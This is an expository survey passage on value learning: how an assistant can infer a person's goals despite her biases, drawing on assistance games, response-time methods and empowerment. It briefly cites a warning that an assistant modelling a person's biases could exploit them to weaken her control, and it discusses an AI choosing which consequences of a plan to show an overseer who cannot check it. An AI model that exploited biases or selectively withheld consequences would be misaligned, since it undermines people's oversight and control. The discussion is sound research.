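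### What words and cross-checks add

Asking has at least one advantage over watching. Unlike the blue and red buttons, the word "fruit" already has a meaning, which the assistant can learn from millions of other speakers. The assistant can also check that the principal uses the word in the usual way by asking her to pass the fruit.

Conversation also makes many errors easier to find. If the assistant suspects that she overlooked the cheaper peanuts, it can show her both packs. If she overrates the granola because she thinks it is healthy, the assistant can tell her what is in it and ask again. If her answers are circular, or change with the order of the options, the assistant can tell that its model is incomplete.

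The model may not have to be exact. Lang and Forré show that an assistant can replace the true model of a person's beliefs with any model that can represent every combination of values and ratings the true model allows, provided the substitute leaves no ambiguity of its own. A designer could therefore include many features that the person might care about without knowing which ones the person uses, but a longer list requires more varied evidence to separate the features. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal features of large AI models, but they have not tested the idea.

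Cross-checking also requires an assumption, that errors in different kinds of feedback are independent given the person's goal. Jeon and colleagues rely on it when they combine feedback by multiplying probabilities. Suppose the assistant compares what she says, what she picks and how she rates it afterward, and each points to the wrong food 10 percent of the time. If all three agree and their errors are independent, the assistant can be 99.9 percent sure, starting from even odds. If a single cause produces the errors in all three, their agreement is no more informative than one answer, and the assistant should be only 90 percent sure.

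Many errors are independent enough for cross-checks to work. A wrapper she overlooks in the shop will not affect how she rates the peanuts at home, and a misleading log does not change what she says about the software once she has tried it. But cross-checks will not expose the person who is mistaken about wanting fruit, because the assistant has nothing to check her use of "want" against in the way it can check "fruit" against the bowl on the table.

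## Can the machine learn how the person responds?

If the assistant knew what the principal wanted on a few occasions, it could compare those goals with her behavior and learn how her goals lead to her behavior. Researchers have tried this in several ways. Others have looked for evidence in how quickly people answer, or have proposed examining how they reach a decision. All these methods make assumptions about the person, and data can test only some of those assumptions.

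### Assumptions that data can refute

The impossibility theorem allows the planner to be anything. Once a designer restricts it, the data may contradict the restriction. Suppose the designer assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1 for every question, and the principal picks pastry over fruit 88 percent of the time and fruit over porridge equally often. Both differences in reward are then 2, so pastry is worth 4 more than porridge, and she should pick it over porridge 98 percent of the time. If she does so only 88 percent of the time, over enough mornings to rule out chance, no reward function fits her choices under this model, so the model is wrong.

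Her breakfasts can therefore refute a constant β, but they can't refute a positive one, because the sign flip leaves all three predictions unchanged.

A failed test does not show which model to use instead. The principal may pay less attention when a choice looks easy, or she may choose porridge out of habit, and correcting the model for one implies a different reward than correcting it for the other. If the designer allows both effects to vary from question to question, every reward function is again consistent with her answers. Some correction is probably still necessary. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, argue that standard methods of eliciting preferences often miss the heuristics people use to decide.

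### Learning the planner from known goals

Suppose the assistant knows that the principal's goal on one occasion was R₀ and sees her follow the policy π₀. Her planner p must then satisfy p(R₀) = π₀. The reversed planner −p would have produced p(−R₀), the policy she would follow if she wanted the opposite. Unless p(−R₀) equals π₀, a single known goal excludes −p. It does not exclude a planner that agrees with hers on R₀ but differs on every other goal, so the assistant must also assume that she plans in much the same way from one task to the next.

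*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this approach with six types of simulated demonstrators that moved around a grid of good and bad squares. One was optimal. Two discounted hyperbolically, one naively and one with foresight. Another looked only a few steps ahead. Of the last two, one overestimated how reliably its moves would work and the other underestimated it. Each type also had a version that made Boltzmann errors.

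The planner was a neural network that predicted a policy from a map and a reward function. The machine trained the network to match a demonstrator, then held it fixed and adjusted the rewards on a new map until the predicted policy matched what the demonstrator did there.

Shah and colleagues compared two settings. In one, the machine received 7,000 policies together with the rewards behind them and had to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. In the other, it received 8,000 policies and no rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards to fit the data. This starting point was meant to steer it away from the sign-flipped solution.

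The score was the reward the machine earned by planning perfectly for the rewards it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum. These are averages over the six demonstrators of each kind:

| The machine's model of the demonstrator | No random errors | Boltzmann errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87 | 47 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75 | 85 |
| Network learned from known goals | 87 | 92 |
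| Network learned from a rational starting point | 84 to 87 | 86 |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 96 | 48 |

Learning helped most with demonstrators who were biased and also made random errors. For the two hyperbolic discounters with Boltzmann errors, learning with known goals raised the average score from 76 percent under the Boltzmann assumption to nearly 99 percent. For demonstrators without random errors, learning did no better than assuming optimality. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square still shows where it is, and in these grids that is nearly all the machine needs to learn.

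They conclude that the benefit of learning a bias is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with an approximate network. Their figures support this only for demonstrators who made no random errors. When demonstrators did make such errors, the exact planner did far worse than the learned network because it treated every error as deliberate.

The rational starting point was essential. When the machine trained the planner and rewards together from scratch, it earned 2.6 percent of the possible reward, although it predicted the demonstrators' moves on altered maps better than any other version. It earned the same 2.6 percent with each of the 12 demonstrators, which suggests that the rewards it inferred were unrelated to their behavior.

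Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that biases carry over between tasks, because people may use different rules of thumb for each. A designer can test this assumption by assigning people goals in several tasks, fitting the planner on some and predicting behavior in the rest. But this test can't detect errors about which goal to pursue. If an experimenter asks the principal to collect green tokens, she may collect them efficiently even if she is wrong to think she wants fruit for breakfast. The machine would then conclude that she pursues her goals well, and would trust her when she asked for fruit.

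### Fitting a single number

Learning a whole planner takes thousands of examples. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, kept the Boltzmann model and fitted only β, separately for each kind of feedback. Steering a robot through a demonstration can be much harder than saying which of two routes is better, so the same person may have a low β for demonstrations and a high one for comparisons. When the person's goals are known, β is also no longer confounded with the scale of the rewards.

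In simulations, the machine learned β from 20 pieces of feedback on four known reward functions, then inferred an unknown one from five more. When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, it did about as well as a machine that knew the true β. If they were more erratic than β = 1 implies, it did much better than a machine that assumed β = 1.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the assistant thinks the principal equally likely to prefer pastry by 2 or fruit by 2. She prefers pastry, but by a slip she takes the fruit. After this one choice, the assistant's belief that she prefers pastry depends on the β it assumes:

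| Assumed β | Belief that she prefers pastry |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.00005 |

Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that when a person chooses a worse option, the probability the model gives her choice under her true goal shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. If she never makes mistakes, her true goal remains among the best explanations whatever β the machine assumes. This is consistent with the earlier result that a wrong β only rescales the rewards, because that result assumes unlimited data and allows rewards of any size, whereas here the machine has five pieces of feedback and a fixed list of possible reward functions.

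Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with biases that no value of β reproduces exactly. Fitting β reduced regret for people who were short-sighted and for people who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not for people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where fitting β helped, the machine often did much worse than one that knew the actual bias.

For short-sighted people, the best-fitting β was about the same across goals, so a value learned on one goal also suited other goals. The best fit for optimists varied with the goal. Before relying on a fitted β, designers can assign people different goals and check whether it changes.

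The model's fit is a less reliable guide. With very strong optimism or pessimism, no reward function that Ghosal and colleagues sampled came close to explaining the behavior, so the poor fit would show that the model was wrong. With extreme short-sightedness, where each step of delay cut a reward's weight by 90%, the model fitted well, but about equally well with every reward function they sampled, so the machine couldn't identify the true one.

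They then tested seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately hard to use. For each reward function, the machine used a β fitted on the other four. Fitting β improved what the machine learned from demonstrations but made no difference with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the machine could choose which kind of feedback to request. In simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when the person was reliable, but less informative when the person was erratic, so a machine with the wrong β may request the less informative kind.

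Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a person to adopt a goal the machine already knows. That may be easy in a driving simulator, but it's harder to see how an assistant could make someone want a particular breakfast in order to learn how they respond.

### Inferring biases while helping

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) describes an assistant that isn't given the person's goal. It starts with a list of possible goals and a list of possible biases, and updates its beliefs about both as it helps. It mostly gives advice of the form "have you considered this?" The person first thinks of an action, then chooses between it and the advice. The assistant predicts this choice by applying the Boltzmann model to the value she places on each action, which her biases may distort. Each choice is therefore evidence about her goal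 and her biases.

In one test, the assistant helped simulated people choose sights for a day trip from a list of 100. About half had an anchoring bias and refused to consider any place more than 500 meters from their current route. If such a person turns down a distant museum, she may dislike museums, or she may never have considered going that far. The assistant could suggest a similar museum near her route. If she accepts, distance was probably the problem.

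From 18 interactions onward, people with this assistant planned significantly better trips than people with any of the alternatives, including one that learned the goal first and then took over. It also did better than versions that assumed everyone had the bias or that nobody did.

In another test, the assistant advised simulated managers who over- or underestimated demand for three products. The managers earned 185.5 on average with advice and 123.7 without it. Automation that watched them for a while and then took over earned at most 165.6, and automation that knew their true goals earned 187.6.

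The assistant could separate goals from biases because its list held only a few kinds of bias, and these affected behavior differently from any change of goal. The list did not include switching whenever the advice was worse, so the sign flip never arose. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the person's real bias is missing from the list, and they doubt that anyone could write a perfect model of a human. They also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of a person's biases could exploit those biases to weaken the person's control.

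### Biases that make goals easier to read

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a machine can often learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. In one of their examples, a rational driver changes lanes in the same way whether or not she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed swerves off the road to overtake, while one who cares less merges normally. The machine can therefore learn more about the short-sighted driver's goal, if it knows she is short-sighted.

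Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with four possible reward functions, so there were 2 bits to learn. A driver who planned three steps ahead revealed about 1 bit, but one who planned seven steps ahead revealed less than 0.01 bits, because that driver behaved in much the same way under all four reward functions. In 20 small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of bias they tried had some setting that made goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did, given enough data. They also proved that in some environments a rational person's behavior reveals nothing about her goal, while a Boltzmann-rational person's behavior reveals it completely. Errors help here, as they did with comparisons, because their frequency shows how much the person cares.

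All this depends on having the right model of how the person responds. When Chan and colleagues interpreted biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the machine sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one farther away. A machine that assumes she compared the two infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

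However, the machine often did better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It even did better when it modeled short-sightedness as steep discounting but the person actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps. The random environments had only 64 possible reward functions, which probably helped keep small errors in the model from having large effects.

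Chan and colleagues used simulated people because testing inference on real ones would require knowing their reward functions, which an experimenter could learn only from their behavior or their reports. If the experimenter misunderstood how biases affected those reports, the test would confirm the misunderstanding. Assigning goals to people avoids this problem, but it replaces their own goals, which the assistant ultimately needs to learn.

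### Training the person to fit the model

A designer could train the person to behave as the model assumes, instead of fitting the model to the person. Chan and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, teaching people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, since short-sighted demonstrations can be more informative.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can be influenced to make comparisons the way a machine assumes they do. Someone comparing two short stretches of a route might judge them by the reward collected along each, or by how well placed each leaves the traveler at the end. Either is reasonable, but a machine that assumes one will misread a person who does the other. In three studies, the researchers showed people the quantities used in the machine's assumed model of their preferences,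 trained them to follow that model, or reworded the question. All three approaches brought people's answers significantly closer to the model.

Showing people quantities from the reward function, training them, and rewording the questions are meant to change how a person expresses her preferences without changing what she prefers. Experimenters can check the expression by assigning her a reward function and seeing whether her answers fit it, but they can't check in the same way that training leaves her own preferences unchanged. A household assistant that is still trying to learn the reward function couldn't show her quantities that come from it. It could still reword its questions or train her, but neither helps if she applies the right procedure to a mistaken idea of what she wants.

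### What response times add

Questions can also show how long a person takes to choose, which the assistant usually ignores. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that these response times can replace an assumption about her errors.

Let v be how much better pastry seems to the principal than fruit on a given morning, and suppose she picks pastry whenever v is positive. On 88 mornings out of 100, v is 1, and on the other 12 it is −10. She usually picks pastry, but the average of v is 0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 10 = −0.32, so on average she prefers fruit. The Boltzmann model excludes this case by assuming that errors are symmetric. Choices alone aren't enough to check that assumption, because nobody observes v.

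Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume instead that people choose faster when the difference they feel is larger, in either direction. Let p be the share of choices in which she picks x over y. Let F_x(t) be the fraction of her x choices that she makes within t seconds, and F_y(t) the same for y. Suppose that for every t,

F_y(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F_x(t)

Then x is worth at least as much to her as y, on average, whatever the distribution of v. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p shows that the condition requires her to choose x at least as often as y within any given time limit.

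The reason is short. Choosing within t seconds means that the size of v exceeds some threshold k. The condition therefore requires v to be above k at least as often as it is below −k, for every k. The average of v is

∫ P(v ≥ k) dk − ∫ P(v ≤ −k) dk

with both integrals running from 0 to infinity, so it can't be negative.

In the breakfast example, suppose she takes one second when v is −10 and three seconds when v is 1. Of the choices she makes within two seconds, 12 are fruit and none are pastry. Pastry therefore fails the condition, and the observer should not conclude that she prefers it. Fruit doesn't meet the corresponding condition either, since she picks pastry far more often when all her choices are counted. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if errors were symmetric, one option or the other would always meet its condition. So if the assumption about speed holds, these data rule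 out symmetric errors, which choices alone could not do.

If errors are symmetric, response times can also reveal preferences between options the person has never compared. Suppose she picks pastry over fruit 80 percent of the time and pastry over porridge 90 percent of the time. The theorem uses one percentile of her response times from each pair, counting only the choices where she picks pastry. That percentile is (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of choices in which she picks pastry, so it is the 25th against fruit and the 11th against porridge. If the response time at the 25th percentile against fruit is longer than the one at the 11th against porridge, her preference for pastry over fruit is weaker than her preference for pastry over porridge, so she prefers fruit to porridge.

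The assumption about speed has good support where answers are objectively right or wrong. For example, people take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close. Studies have found the same pattern in choices about money, risk and delay, but some of this evidence is partly circular because it comes from studies that estimated how much people valued the options by assuming a standard error model.

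Response times don't show whether a person prefers what she chooses. A person who gives in to the smell of butter may reach for the pastry at once, and the test would count her speed as evidence that she prefers it. More generally, timing is part of her behavior, and the reversed reward function produces the same choices at the same speeds when paired with a planner that picks the worse option, and does so faster the worse it is.

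### Measuring the strength of a preference

A more detailed model can also measure how strong a preference is. *Preference-based bandits* are a type of learning problem in which a system searches for a person's favorite option by asking her to compare pairs. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combines this problem with the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In that model, evidence accumulates at random but drifts toward the better option at a rate u, the difference in reward. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a or −a. A cautious person has a large a, and so decides slowly but consistently. If c is 1 when she chooses one option and −1 when she chooses the other, then

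P(c = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au)) and average c / average decision time = u/a

The first formula is the Boltzmann model with β = 2a. Choices reveal only the product 2au, as before, but times reveal the ratio u/a, and together they determine both numbers. Consider two people who each pick pastry over fruit 88 percent of the time:

| Strength of preference (u) | Caution (a) | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
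| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.05 |

The person with the weaker preference chooses just as consistently because she takes four times as long. This difference in time lets the model separate β from the scale of the rewards, but only because the model fixes the noise in everyone's evidence at 1. If a person's noise, caution and strength of preference all doubled, her choices and times would stay the same. Comparing two people's strengths of preference therefore requires an assumption about their noise.

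Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. A shopper who skips almost every product in an online store reveals little by each refusal, but a quick refusal suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one. In simulations based on three datasets of people's choices and response times, including the times consistently reduced the chance of picking the wrong favorite. The simulated answers came from the diffusion model, fitted to each participant, so these tests could not show how the results would change when real people depart from the model.

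One such departure is likely when people compare texts. The method treats the time a person spends taking in the question as constant, but *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that in language tasks it may depend on the text. A person might take 30 seconds to choose between two chatbot answers because they are long, not because she finds them equally good. Distracted workers on crowdsourcing sites also produce unreliable times. But response times may help to detect some distortions. Alos Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, use them to estimate response bias in surveys, so that researchers can correct for it.

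### Looking inside the decision

Choices, answers and times are all behavior, so the theorem covers them. Armstrong has proposed going further and looking at how a person reaches a decision. He develops the idea with Alice, the poker player who may want either Bob's money or his affection. In *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, he sets out what she does in each case:

| | She thinks Bob's hand is worse | She thinks Bob's hand is better |
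|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | Call | Fold |
| She wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

Seeing Alice call rules out two of the four combinations of goal and belief, but both goals and both beliefs remain possible. Asking her may not help, because people have strong reasons to mislead others about both poker and attraction. Giving her more options, such as raising, would make the four combinations easier to tell apart. But a realistic observer would then have to consider more motives and beliefs about how Bob will react.

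In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong imagines reading the program that Alice runs. It estimates her chance of winning as

a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂

where h₁ depends on her cards, h₂ depends on how confident Bob seems, and a is the weight she gives to the cards. One version of the program calls if the estimate is above 0.5, and another calls if it is below. With suitable values of a, both versions call in this hand. Someone who sees only the call can't tell them apart, but someone who reads the program can see which way the inequality points. Because the theorem concerns only the policy, evidence of this kind lies outside it.

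Reading the program still requires interpretation. h₂ might measure how good Bob's hand is, or Alice might think he is a bluffer and treat confidence as a sign of weakness, in which case the same inequality would express the opposite goal. Armstrong suggests looking at how h₂ changes as Alice learns more. If it moves in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, it is more plausibly an estimate of his hand. He thinks only a few interpretations of a sufficiently rich program would make sense.

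He proposes applying this to the judgments people make about one another. People mostly agree that the taste of chocolate should affect what someone pays for it, and that hearing some random digits should not. They would agree less about whether a rude seller should matter. Such judgments come from models of what people want and where they go wrong. These models are similar enough from person to person that a machine might learn them once and apply them to everyone.

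*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* lists three ways to find these models. A machine could examine them directly in the brain. It could look for regret and surprise, which show that events did not match what someone expected. Or it could treat certain statements as truthful, such as what a relaxed and sober person confides to a computer, but not what a worker with an insecure job says in front of the whole office. Only direct examination uses evidence beyond behavior. For the other two, a designer must first decide which behavior counts as regret and which circumstances make people honest.

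A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objects that people's models of one another are no easier to identify than their preferences. Armstrong concedes this but does not think either problem is insoluble. When people imagine a situation, they label some outcomes as better than others, and he thinks neuroscience could eventually find those labels. He adds the normative assumption that the labels correspond to what people really want, though conflicts between labels would still need to be resolved.

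The commenter finds this the most promising approach to learning human values, but expects that most neuroscientists would say they can't do it now or within ten years. A machine would also need to determine whose preferences it had found. When the principal imagines what a friend would like for breakfast, her brain may label the friend's favorite food as the better choice, even if she can't stand it herself.

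## Can a machine help well without identifying the goal?

None of these methods identifies a person's goals without assuming something about her, but an assistant may be able to help her without identifying them. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a retrospective on *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, describes a naive plan that researchers once considered, which was to infer a reward function for human values from a huge record of human behavior and then train an AI to maximize it. That plan depends on getting the reward function right. For assistance games, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* instead measures failure by how much less reward the person and the assistant get than they would under the best joint policies, so an assistant that never learns the goal can still do well if its actions suit the person.

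### Acting on what the hypotheses share

Suppose the assistant thinks the principal is equally likely to want pastry, fruit or porridge, and it has time for one job before she comes downstairs:

| Job | She wants pastry | She wants fruit | She wants porridge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm a pastry | 6 | −4 | −4 | −0.67 |
| Cut up fruit | −4 | 6 | −4 | −0.67 |
| Cook porridge | −4 | −4 | 6 | −0.67 |
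| Lay the table | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Laying the table is better than doing nothing under all three goals, though it is not the best job under any of them. Preparing a food that she wants with probability p has an expected value of 6p − 4(1 − p), which exceeds the value of laying the table, 2, only if p is above 0.6. Until the assistant is 60 percent sure that she wants a particular food, it should lay the table.

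*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) argues that this kind of help is easier to get from an assistance game than from a system that first learns a reward function and then acts on it. In its example, a robot has to bake a pie but can't yet ask which filling the person wants. It can make the dough, which every filling needs, and leave the rest until she is available. A system that finishes learning before it acts can't plan around an answer it expects later.

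The same reasoning shows which questions are worth asking. If the principal answers truthfully, asking which food she wants raises the value of the assistant's best job from 2 to 6, so the question is worth up to 4. Asking which plates she likes is worth nothing if the plates don't affect the reward, even though the answer would tell the assistant more about her.

Asking for help matters most when a mistake is permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, study agents that ask for help to avoid irreparable errors. They prove that any algorithm that avoids such errors in their setting also earns high reward, meaning that its average shortfall per step shrinks toward zero. The agent can therefore be careful without losing effectiveness, but it needs reliable help.

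All three goals in the table depend on the assumption that the principal acts to get what she wants. Each has a reversed version that fits her behavior equally well, and under the reversed goals, laying the table is worth −2. If the assistant keeps the reversed goals among its hypotheses, then for every action there is at least one hypothesis under which that action is no better than doing nothing.

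An assistant that weighs hypotheses by their probability is less fragile. If the reversed goals have a total probability of q, laying the table is worth 2(1 − q) − 2q = 2 − 4q, which is positive as long as q is below one half. But the principal's behavior can't change the odds between a goal and its reversal, so the designer has to supply a low q. If each goal is as likely as its reversal, every job in the table is worth zero on average, and the assistant can do no better than the regret bound allows. An assistant can therefore help well while knowing much less than the whole goal, but it still needs an assumption about the goal's sign.

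### A building game with 10^400 goals

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested how far an assistant can get while most of the goal is unknown. Their game, built around the video game Minecraft, has more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. A person sees the blueprint of a house and builds it from blocks. The assistant sees the blocks and the person's moves, but not the blueprint, and the two can't talk. The pair gains a point each time either of them correctly places or breaks a block, and loses a point for each incorrect move. The assistant can do some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, with little knowledge of the house, but it needs to know a lot to add the decorations.

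Shah, Freire and colleagues showed that once the designer has fixed a model of how the person behaves, finding the best assistant is a POMDP, a planning problem for a single agent. Laidlaw and colleagues use this result. Their assistant uses a neural network to predict which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. It then searches through possible sequences of moves, averaging over its predictions, so it can help without having to decide which house the person wants. With a simulated person, it built 27 percent of the house and reduced the number of times the person placed or broke a block from 200 to 158. The best assistant they trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm built 7 percent.

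The simulated person is the response model, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions of it. Two came from reinforcement learning and acted almost optimally or with something close to Boltzmann errors. Three imitated recordings of five people, who built houses from known blueprints in 18 sessions, half of them with an expert human helper. The last three combined imitation with planning. The table shows four of the eight:

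| Model of the person | Error in predicting real people's actions | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Near-optimal | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models of the builder and tested it with all of them. The assistants trained with the two reward-based models did worst. Those trained with imitation and planning did best, and the researchers used one of these in the rest of their experiments. So even if an assistant doesn't have to identify the house, it still needs a good model of the builder.

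They compared this assistant with two others that resemble common language-model products. One learned to predict a builder's next move and acted when it was confident, like software that autocompletes code. The other had further training to imitate the expert helper. When helping the simulated person, these two built 2 and 3 percent of the house, while the assistant trained in the assistance game built 26 percent.

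Sixteen people then took part in a user study. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times, in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the assistance-game assistant and with a human expert. Participants didn't know which helper they had. They rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, the assistance-game assistant's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after someone broke one or two wrong ones.

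### Language models that ask

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing a user who has a task and another judging whether the chatbot completed it. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model in much the same way. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. A simulated user who knew the full description answered the model's questions without volunteering anything. The model then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of hidden details it included.

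They judge a question by how much the answer is likely to improve the result. If someone asks for a picture of a family at breakfast, the assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table. The table probably matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalog.

Training raised the share of hidden details the model recovered from 28 to 78 percent when a simulated user answered one question per detail. When the model couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14 percent both before and after training, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. When the trained model could choose how many questions to ask, it stopped too soon and recovered fewer details.

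M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 rounds. Participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The trained model's questions improved the match about twice as much as the original model's, though the gains were small on the researchers' scale. With the trained model, participants also answered fewer questions (2.8 on average instead of 4.9) and finished sooner (440 seconds instead of 534), although the questions and answers were longer. The researchers found no significant advantage for the trained model when participants answered fewer than two questions.

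*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) reports a test of untrained models in which Mistral-Small-24B asked an average of 6 questions, Qwen3.5-27B asked 4 and Gemma-4-26B asked 2. Most of the questions were about whether a plan fitted the person's goal, and fewer than 20 percent of Qwen's were purely about the goal. Asking about plans may be sensible, because the person can reject a bad plan without explaining everything she wants.

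### Familiar and unfamiliar choices

In both user studies, the assumed response model was accurate enough for the people and tasks involved. M R and colleagues trained their assistant with a simulated user who answered every question. The training still helped when they tested the assistant with real participants, who stopped when they liked.

However, an assistant with the wrong model of a person can do harm. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan and colleagues simulated people who were still learning which options gave the best rewards. An assistant that modeled this learning correctly improved the results of all four kinds of imperfect learner. An assistant that modeled people as already knowing the best options and making only random errors could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

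Both user studies also gave participants their goals. A participant with a blueprint or a photograph in front of her can always check what she is supposed to want, unlike the person who asks for fruit and is mistaken about wanting it. M R and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be uncertain or may change during the conversation. Users in both studies could also evaluate everything the assistant did. The builders, for example, could see a misplaced block and break it. An assistant far more capable than its user might propose a plan with consequences she can't foresee, and 18 recorded building sessions give little indication of how she would respond.

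Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2015 that more data would not close this gap. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open, because the AI still needs a model of the person's mistakes.

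An assistant can't learn to choose better than the principal just by modeling her more accurately. A perfectly accurate model of her breakfasts chooses pastry on 88 mornings out of 100 and fruit on the other 12, just as she does. To do better, the assistant has to know whether the pastry or the fruit choices are the mistakes. Christiano concludes that the error model is the main part of the problem, and he doubts that writing one would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behavior. Asking what the brain is optimizing for doesn't help either, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success.

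Christiano made this argument before Armstrong and Mindermann published their theorem. His version is less formal but in one way harder to answer, because a designer who ruled out the sign-flipped goal by assumption would still have to say which of a person's thousands of habits are errors. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but expects them to fail for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have effects far outside any one domain.

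One reply is that an assistant can be more capable than a person without correcting her judgment. The building assistant saves people work, and a better one could save them more, while they still decide what the house should look like. This works as long as people can judge the results. A mayor who approves an AI's plan for a city can't inspect it block by block, so the AI has to decide which of the plan's consequences to show her. To do that, it needs some idea of which ones she would care about and which she would overlook by mistake.

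### Widening a person's options

A commenter on Christiano's post suggests that when a preference is unclear, an AI could default to maximizing the person's agency. Researchers have developed a version of this idea called empowerment. In an example from Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, a robot can open doors for a person whose destination is unknown. If it opens only door B and the person wants to go elsewhere, it has not helped. It could instead open B and C, which lead to different places. It could leave A closed because it is too small for the person, and D because it leads to the same place as C. Their method, *AvE* (2020), adds a measure of the person's empowerment to the robot's reward.

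*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to more complicated settings. It measures empowerment by how much information a person's current action carries about future states. If the assistant serves porridge whatever the person reaches for, her action carries no information about her breakfast. If it serves whichever of two foods she reaches for, and she picks them equally often, her action carries 1 bit. With four foods picked equally often, it carries 2 bits. The assistant can estimate this information from what she does and what happens next, without asking what she wants.

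Myers and colleagues also prove a connection with reward. Let E be the person's total empowerment over time, and let J be the reward she can expect on average across all the goals she might have. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where e ≈ 2.718, so a high E guarantees a high J. The theorem assumes that every state is reachable, that the possible reward functions are spread evenly, and that the person is Boltzmann-rational with a positive β. The method itself runs without a response model, but the guarantee that it helps relies on one, including the usual assumption about the sign. A person who reliably chose the worse option would get less of what she wants from having more influence.

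They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate people. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues' method | Inferring a reward | AvE | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

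In the cramped room, the assistant that inferred a reward did much worse than one that acted at random. The comparison covers only one way of inferring rewards, and Myers and colleagues haven't tested their method with real people. Still, the result shows that acting on a poor guess about someone's goal can be worse than acting without one.

Myers and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that some goals reduce a person's options. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on vacation, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having one. Similarly, a person who prefers fruit but gives in to the smell of butter may want the assistant to keep pastry out of the house, but an assistant that maximizes her options will keep buying it. The assistant has to know something about her goal to recognize that she is better off without the option.

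Because the measure depends on what a person actually does, it can also favor options she dislikes. If the principal picks pastry over fruit 88 percent of the time, her choice carries only 0.53 bits. A choice between two foods she dislikes equally, and so picks equally often, would carry a full bit. An assistant that looked only at the next breakfast would offer her the two foods she dislikes.

### If there is no single true goal

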